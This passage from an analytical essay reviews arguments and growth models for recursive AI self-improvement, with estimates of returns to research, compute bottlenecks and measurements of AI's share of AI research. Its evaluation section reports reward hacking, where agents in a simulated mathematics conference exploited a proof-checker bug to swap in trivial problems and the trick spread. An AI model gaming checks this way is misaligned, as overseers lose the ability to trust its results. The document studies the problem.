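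But Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games, and every game ends with a clear winner, whereas designing a better AI means running expensive experiments whose results are often hard to interpret. AlphaGo Zero, which a team of people designed, beat the human tradition of playing Go, but Good's step 3 requires beating the human tradition of building Go programs.

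In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello objects to the transistor comparison. Many physicists had more time, colleagues and books than Albert Einstein did at the Swiss patent office, yet he discovered special relativity. If surroundings explained nearly everything, one of those better-placed physicists should have discovered it first. Crivello concludes that civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member. This is plausible for a new theory, which one person can work out and everyone else can then use, but much less so for a TSMC chip factory, which needs many people however fast any one of them is.

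In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky takes seriously a subtler version of Chollet's argument. People have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, partly because people have better brains and partly because they have cumulative culture. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, our species could gain from crossing it only once. An AI trained on human writing would already be past that threshold, and a better brain might not give it a second leap as large as the one that separates us from chimpanzees.

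Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some thresholds in accumulating knowledge, but he is extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. Humans can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, which AI systems might be able to do, so we may be only just past the threshold. He allows that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect, so that 100 million people who share knowledge badly could outdo a thousand machines that share it perfectly. But that would make the printing press hard to explain, because it only improved an ability that people already had, yet the gains that followed seem larger than those from writing. This evidence is suggestive at best, since many other things changed after the invention of printing.

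### Bottlenecks and straight lines

Chollet's third claim is that whenever one part of a system improves itself, other parts start to hold it back, so progress ends up roughly linear or levels off. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, even though it had far more resources. He also says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

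Vinding similarly objects that even if a million times as many agents were writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them up, and relieving those shortages would take the whole economy. For Vinding, asking whether intelligence can explode means asking "can the economy explode?" The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, is more optimistic than Naam about AI in general, but he also rules out a takeoff within days or weeks because he thinks testing each candidate for an improved AI will take too long.

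Chollet's claim is wrong as a general law. Yudkowsky and Crivello point to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially or faster over long periods even though many things could have held it back. Crivello uses output per person, so his curve doesn't simply reflect a larger population. But growth in the whole economy is poor evidence about any one field. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracies for this and doesn't expect a single unified machine to have the same problem.

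How much effort past progress took also matters. Bostrom argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, so a smarter designer could easily go faster. Thorstad thinks this rests on a misunderstanding, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. If people had to keep increasing their effort to maintain the pace, an AI would have to do the same before it could speed up progress.

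Chollet's claim about whether brains are a bottleneck looks too strong. Crivello observes that AI companies were already offering researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars, which they would hardly do if more brainpower made no difference. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but couldn't do new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast.

His guess assumes that researchers spend very little of their time waiting. If they alternate between thinking and waiting, and only the thinking speeds up, a fiftyfold gain is possible only if waiting originally took no more than about 2% of the time. If it took 20%, making researchers think 1,000 times faster would speed up progress only about 5 times. Measuring that percentage could settle much of the disagreement between critics who stress bottlenecks and those who expect an explosion.

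Yudkowsky thinks faster thinking would speed up some fields much more than others. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still mostly be waiting for telescope time, while mathematicians would need little besides their own thoughts. He also notes that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, they would presumably keep it running, as particle physicists do. This suggests that faster thinking would speed up a lot of research, at least until other bottlenecks appeared.

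### A system only has to add something

The loop can start without any system that matches the human design effort. In the laboratory with 500 researchers, a model that does 5 units of work a day alongside them shortens a two-year project by about a week. If its successor does 50 units, the next project finishes about two months early. The researchers still do most of the work in both cases, but each model speeds up development of the next by more than the previous model did. This counts as recursive self-improvement on the broad definition, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses, explicitly including cases in which people do almost all the work.

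Self-improvement starts when models make a useful contribution to the research and that contribution grows from one model to the next. A model can do this without beating every person. It could be worse than all 500 researchers at most of their job and still save them a week by checking code quickly. A model that does beat every person may still contribute little. If it is slightly better than the best researcher but needs so much hardware that the laboratory can run only one copy, it adds little more than one extra researcher would.

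Yudkowsky calls Good's standard "sufficient, but far more than necessary" and thinks that even fully autonomous improvement might begin well below it. His evidence is natural selection, which produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding of computer science. This took an immense number of trials, but an AI less intelligent than human computer scientists might succeed with far fewer, because it could search more cleverly than evolution and use each improvement in the next search. Evolution is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement requires human-level insight, but it doesn't show how many trials a machine would need.

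Starting the loop is also much easier than reaching the crossover, the point after which most further improvement comes from the system itself. In the example, the model reaches that point when it does more than 500 units a day. A long period could pass between 5 units and 500 in which AI research speeds up, people remain essential to it, and neither side of the debate is proved wrong.

*Foom & Doom 1* responds to people who doubt that systems could ever do without human help at the end of that period. It points out that groups of humans start companies and fly to the Moon without angels stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track, and argues that future AI systems with the same general abilities shouldn't need humans to do this for them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human supervision is necessary in principle, but it applies only to AI systems with the abilities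 of a whole human group, including the ability to organise themselves. Meeting the individual standard doesn't guarantee those abilities.

### The case for improving together

If a system only has to add to a human effort, developers might try to make the combination as good as possible. Weston and Foerster (2025), who both worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, propose this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors, instead of trying to remove people as soon as possible.

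Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI systems would make faster progress by working together because they are good at different things. Major advances in AI have usually combined new data with a new method. In image recognition, for example, researchers needed both ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet, a neural network that could learn from it. Finding such combinations took years and many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect that an AI trained specifically to collaborate would shorten the search, just as training models to write code has made them better at coding.

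They also think it would be safer to keep people involved. A system that improves itself alone might pursue a badly specified goal through several generations, while people who take part in every step have more chances to notice and correct it. They want human researchers to become more capable too, and call the result "co-superintelligence", which they still expect to include an AI that can improve itself.

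The argument about speed holds only while people's contributions to the research outweigh the delay they cause. If an AI system runs an experiment in an hour and a person takes a week to review it, the two together will be slower than the system alone unless the review catches something important. Weston and Foerster wrote their position paper in December 2025, when they could still say that people did most AI research, and they didn't measure joint research against autonomous research. The argument about safety doesn't depend on people being faster, so a laboratory might reasonably keep them involved even after they had become the slowest part of the process.

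### What the current system supplies, and what money can buy

For a real system, it is worth finding out what share of the inputs to the next system the current one supplies, and whether its owner can buy the rest.

A designer doesn't have to outdo its suppliers. An engineer can use a computer without knowing how to make a lithography machine, and so can an AI. Vinding is right that large technology companies depend entirely on the wider economy, but this slows them down only when the economy can't supply what they want. Yudkowsky expects an AI to expand onto existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

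Yudkowsky also anticipates Hanson asking why AI systems wouldn't have to spend most of their time earning a living, as people do. He answers that an AI well ahead of its rivals could earn enough with a small part of its computing power. That seems right for one leading project, but many equally good systems would compete for the same work and push down the price.

The table applies the check to an invented laboratory.

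| Input to the next model | Share the current model supplies | Who supplies the rest | Time needed to double the supply |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Program code | 90% | The laboratory's engineers | Weeks |
| Choice of experiments | 30% | The laboratory's researchers | Months of hiring |
| Computing power | 0% | Chipmakers and data centres | Over a year |
| Results of a six-month trial | 0% | Members of the public | Six months for any new trial |

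This laboratory would probably mention the 90% in an announcement. But if its next model needs twice as much computing power, the completion date depends mostly on when the laboratory can get the chips, and even a model that wrote all of the code would hardly bring that date forward. The laboratory may wait only weeks if it can outbid its competitors for existing chips. Laboratories can't all outbid each other, though, so an input that one company can easily buy may still limit the whole field.

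The share of work a model does is also easy to misread. A model may write 90% of the code because code now takes less effort to produce and engineers ask for much more of it. A more informative measure is how much later the next model would have arrived without the current one.

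## Modelling whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls

Recursive self-improvement has begun if an AI model helps produce its successor a month sooner. It speeds up only if that successor brings the next model forward by more than a month. It stalls if each new model requires more research for a smaller gain. Economists and AI researchers have described both outcomes with fairly simple equations, but nobody has good measurements of their inputs.

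### Three routes to a better successor

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI systems to improve later AI systems and compare each with a process that made humans more capable.

One route is better designs, including code, training methods and chips. The human counterpart, genetic evolution, is very slow. An AI system can edit its own code quickly, so this route may matter far more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

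Systems can also improve by accumulating better data. Proofs, software tools, simulators and notes all save later systems from repeating work, as books do for people. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero kept the same design but reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by repeatedly training on the results of its own searches.

AI systems could also improve through division of labour. Specialists do more with the same resources, and a group can reinvest what it saves in further specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Albert Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt, even with all the right books. They don't know how much this will matter for AI. Today's groups of agents often use one general model with different instructions, and they gain mainly from working in parallel.

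Humanity, too, built up its collective advantage through accumulated data and division of labour. However, most of the mathematics is about better designs, because software efficiency is comparatively easy to put into an equation.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the problem in one line:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent.

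Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance is constant, every doubling of *I* takes equally long, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, each doubling takes half as long as the last. All the doublings fit into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.
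- If recalcitrance rises as *I*², each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

Bostrom used the falling case to show how an explosion could happen. Thorstad notes that intelligence in Bostrom's example grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity as month 18 approaches. Bostrom based the assumption on his claim that computers had improved under roughly constant design effort.

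The effort was far from constant. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and money. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and he seems clearly right. But progress could still accelerate if optimisation power rose faster than recalcitrance.

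### The software-only model

The standard model of that race adapts a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the model in four steps.

1. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a laboratory gets from each unit of computing power.
2. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of *A* is *g* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *δ* is a constant. The parallel exponent *λ* sets how well the labour adds up, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth that a given amount of research produces.
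3. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. Then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much work on the same machines.
4. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

*g* = *θA*^(*λ* − *β*), where *θ* = *δC*^*λ*.

Each doubling of *A* therefore has two effects. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies growth by 2^*λ*, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides growth by 2^*β*. Progress speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*. The returns parameter, *r* = *λ*/*β*, expresses the same condition as a single number. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and the threshold is *r* = 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*, which has the same threshold.)

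Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with *β* = 1, where the first doubling takes one unit of time.

| *λ* | *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 | as long as the last | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20.2 | No limit |

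In the top row, the doubling times add up to 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. In the bottom row, with the same first doubling time, efficiency would take about 20 years to rise a thousandfold, and progress would keep slowing.

An *r* above 1 doesn't determine how sharply progress accelerates. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1. An *r* of 1.2 could come from a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about 15 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times.

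Nobody expects *A* to become infinite. An equation like this can fit well for a while and then fail, as forecasts of population growth did. Thorstad mentions a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that the curve can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. If a laboratory must spend at least a month training each new model before the model can help, the curve never becomes vertical, though growth might still be faster than exponential.

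### When computing power runs short

The model assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and if that stays fixed, extra thinking may achieve less and less. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If computing power for experiments, *K*, and labour, *L*, have equal weight, research output is

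(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. This gets harder as *ρ* falls, and below zero, output has a ceiling however much thinking is available. At very large negative values, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

When *K* and *L* both equal 1, output is also 1. If AI systems then supply unlimited labour while *K* stays at 1, and *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(1/*ρ*), which is 2 at *ρ* = −1 and 32 at *ρ* = −0.2.

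| *ρ* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Any ceiling on research output eventually stops the acceleration, and growth then slows because the remaining ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when *ρ* is below zero, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

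The height of the ceiling still matters a great deal. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. If their computing power had grown at the same rate, a twofold rise in research output would equal about ten months of ordinary expansion, and a 32-fold rise would equal about four years. An AI system that produced those four years of growth in a few months could change the world without causing an "explosion" in the mathematical sense.

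Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily staff can replace computing power. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the laboratories' mix of computing power and staff changed with wages and computing prices. If a laboratory buys much more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

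Two versions of the model gave opposite results. The version based on raw computing power put *ρ* at about 0.6, which means no ceiling. The version based on how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models showed almost no substitution, which corresponds to a very large negative *ρ*. Raw computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of each frontier-scale experiment had risen faster than wages because the largest models kept growing.

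The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. They also assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put 90% of its research and development computing into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the definitions may differ.

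Bottlenecks can also appear inside the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts" in which AI systems rapidly improve one part of the process until little improvement is left to make. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, training would still use half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

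A laboratory can try to overcome a shortage by spending more money. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model economic loops in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips and data. No loop has to be strong enough by itself to accelerate progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on training adds 0.3 and spending on experiments adds 0.2, the total is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, so an acceleration of this kind would leave more time to react.

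### What the evidence says about *r*

Research productivity can fall even when *r* is above 1, as it did in Bloom and colleagues' semiconductor data. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. This didn't lead to explosive growth because better chips don't turn into more chip designers. For AI to differ, automated research would have to turn better AI into more research effort.

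For AI software, the estimates are much closer to 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used data on computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision and language models. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) use such evidence to argue that acceleration is plausible. Tadepalli (2026) compares their results with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

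| Source | Main evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

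These six estimates aren't independent. For example, Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the same earlier estimates as Davidson and Houlden. Nearly all the ranges span or touch 1, the value at which the forecast changes from speeding up to slowing down.

The basic way to measure *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives *r* = 1. They also list two other estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier, 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research input still tripled each year, these would make *r* about 0.8 and 2.1.

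Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI progress raises research productivity. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying software efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With *r* = 1, each point must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of what the loop needs. This estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are unreliable, and they think the true value has been rising.

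Tadepalli objects that a single measure of progress hides two requirements. AI systems must become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and they must also become able to do others. If only efficiency improves, researchers eventually spend all their time on tasks AI can't do, and the project moves at their pace. If AI systems can do more tasks but don't become more efficient, the laboratory spreads a fixed amount of AI labour more thinly.

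He estimates the range of tasks models can do from the length of job they complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and attributes a little under half of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, the returns on range are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the returns on efficiency are only 1.07. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible values, both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

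Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as a probability. It mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency grows, which his sources put at anywhere from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. His model also omits computing power for experiments, so the figure is too optimistic about acceleration if experiments are a serious bottleneck. But it also omits the possibility that AI systems will choose research directions much better than any person, which would make acceleration more likely.

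A rising curve of AI progress doesn't show that *r* is above 1 either, because laboratories have also been adding staff and chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. The top row of the earlier table passes, since each doubling uses 0.87 times as much computing as the one before. A company doesn't pass if it halves the time it takes to double its efficiency by building four times as many data centres.

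### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad offers five reasons to doubt that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow growth, that physical limits will stop it, and that large gains in computing produce only small gains in intelligence.

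The standard model already uses *β* to account for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the supply of artificial researchers compounds over the same rounds. Genewein and colleagues note that an eighteenfold increase in human chip researchers took decades, whereas at recent growth rates a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after a little over a year. They accept that the extra researchers would help only with the thinking part of research.

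Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of the process doesn't speed up, as when researchers have to wait for experiments, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is the same problem as a negative *ρ*, and its importance depends on a number that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. Proponents can reply that a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but that is a weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks.

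Physical limits seem certain to matter eventually. Chipmakers already build transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if they use too much energy. A software-only model avoids these problems by holding hardware fixed, but software must have limits too. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to those limits as a separate unknown, because acceleration that began close to them would end quickly.

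The objection that more computing power brings only small gains is the most relevant to human standards. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers' intelligence grew as much. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

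Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in AI models, whose scores on the Epoch index rise by a fixed amount, about 4.5 points, each time efficiency doubles (6.5 points for each factor of *e*). Scores can still rise at an accelerating rate, because if each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so does each 4.5-point gain. But even a thousandfold rise in efficiency adds only about 45 points.

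Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for arguing from a single case. Chalmers suggests that small differences in design ability produce large differences in the systems designed, and compares Alan Turing with an average human. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so his success is little evidence of what would happen in the hundredth round of self-improvement. The estimates of *r* have a milder form of this weakness because they describe past research and may not hold at much higher levels of efficiency.

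Other philosophers and AI researchers have since answered the sceptics. *Rebooting the singularity* announces a paper, written with Davidson, that argues on philosophical and empirical grounds for taking the hypothesis more seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes the more limited claim that, although the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

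Thorstad has good reason to demand strong evidence for sustained growth across many orders of magnitude. But a system that already beat every individual might need much less growth to overtake a particular human group, so this more limited claim is much easier to support. If a tenfold gain in efficiency were enough, the system would reach it in about four times as long as the first doubling took, even in the slowing case with *r* = 0.8.

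### Experiments that take months

AI researchers that think very fast would still have to wait for experimental results. Genewein and colleagues point out that they would have to run larger and larger experiments, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and training data as constraints that could slow software progress.

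Eth and Davidson reply that the experiments could keep getting faster, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of a three-month training run can repeat it in about six weeks.

A laboratory can also keep the training run at three months and train a better model, as competition encourages it to do. The reply works fully only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments at the old scale. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase effective computing power equally for research and for training, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of experiments at the frontier.

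The disagreement therefore depends on how well the results of small experiments predict those of large ones. If a researcher can learn the same lesson from a run a thousandth of the size, the laboratory can test a thousand ideas with the computing power needed for one full-size run. Human researchers already do this to some extent. The bottleneck would ease if AI researchers did it better, but it would get worse if important behaviour appeared only in the largest models.

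None of this helps with experiments outside the computer. An AI system can propose a new material in seconds, but the chemical reactions needed to make it still take just as long. That delay slows self-improvement only if the system needs the material to build its successor.

### Judging work that nobody can check

A self-improving system also has to identify which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers. People can check a system's work while they understand it, but they may be unable to recognise a better answer once the system surpasses them. Automated tests are faster, but a system under strong pressure to score well may find ways to pass without doing what the testers wanted.

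Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to its own training, of which 50 would help. A test accepts 90% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones, so it accepts 45 good and about 48 bad. Suppose the next system is better at producing changes that look good, and the test accepts 20% of the bad ones. It then accepts 190 bad changes along with the 45 good ones. The laboratory's test results may improve while its models get worse.

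Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish or stop the cheats.

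Mathematics is one of the easier fields to check, since repairing the proof checker would restore a reliable test. No comparable test exists for whether a model has become better at research in general. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests automatically, or judging systems by whether they make real scientific progress. Real progress is harder to fake but slow to appear, so researchers would again have to wait for results.

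The standard equation has no separate term for any of this. Bad evaluation would make research less productive, and if it got worse as systems improved, *β* would effectively be higher than past data suggest. Estimates from years when people could still judge most of the work can't show how large that effect would be.

### The same curve for two different systems

Even perfect measurements of *A* wouldn't show which human standard a system had passed, because *A* measures how much work a laboratory gets from its computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls rapid growth in *A* an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" and says an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. It treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

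Two hypothetical laboratories each raise *A* a thousandfold, and their graphs of *A* have the same shape. The first starts with 100 copies of a system that does research about as well as an average researcher, and ends up with 100,000. No copy beats the best human at anything, so the system still fails the individual standard, although the copies together might outdo a large research field. The second laboratory starts with one copy of a system that already beats every individual on every test. It ends up with 1,000 copies, which together might or might not match the same field.

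The standard model treats these gains as interchangeable because it counts all research in the same units. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. His own model avoids this for research as a whole but keeps the same assumption within each task, where doing a job brilliantly counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower price. If a system became the world's best researcher at choosing experiments, his model would represent that as a gain in efficiency.

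Efficiency can also rise without much effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might improve quickly at optimising training code, where a computer can check each result within minutes, but slowly at running a factory or negotiating with a supplier. The loop would speed up and *A* would rise steeply, but the systems would still be far behind a company like ASML at most of its work.

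## Measuring how much AI research AI systems now do

Models of self-improvement usually begin at the point where AI systems do all the research. In 2026, AI systems did only part of it, and their share seems large or small depending on what one measures. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced.

### Code, working hours and opinions

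Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The eightfold figure compares engineers who have Claude with engineers at the same company two years earlier, not Claude with a person. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent four years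 on those fixes, so they can't have brought the next model forward by anything close to that long.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey used in the report. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

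*Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents' total working time had been lower than humans'. An agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to this total as one that succeeds, so the figure measures how heavily researchers use agents but not how much the agents achieve.

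Sunehag points out that each improvement may come to require more total computation but less human effort. If human effort was limiting the pace of research, the next model arrives sooner despite the extra computation.

### Tasks with a score

AI systems are easiest to compare directly with people on tasks where success is already defined. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

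The human baseline is one skilled person working for at most one working day, so the result doesn't show that Claude beats the best person, or the same person given a month. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. But these limits don't easily account for the multiple's rise from 3 to 52 on the same code.

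Another of Anthropic's comparisons used a team of agents and a more open problem. The agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

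If the two researchers worked ordinary hours, they put in about 80 hours between them, and the agents had ten times as long. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the agents did better research or just more of it. This may not matter to a laboratory with a budget, since the agents cost only about $22 an hour. More seriously, Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

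*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which uses stronger human opponents, is designed to measure how well a model chooses and interprets experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test can only describe experiments. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The eight tasks include choosing data for training a language model, and each run gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

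Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same AI coder but had to design and interpret experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The average was about three experts per task, so beating the baseline means beating the best of about three experts, not the best of 24 as people sometimes say. The best of three is on average at the 75th percentile of the group they come from, which is a respectable standard but well short of the world's best.

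Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on their main measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A score of 2 means the model needs half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same result. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

This score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of the models' final results, however, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true if results improve quickly at the start of a run and slowly near the end, because a model that finishes only a little ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final result much earlier. The three-month figure is more relevant to reaching a known standard with fewer resources, and the slower one to getting better results.

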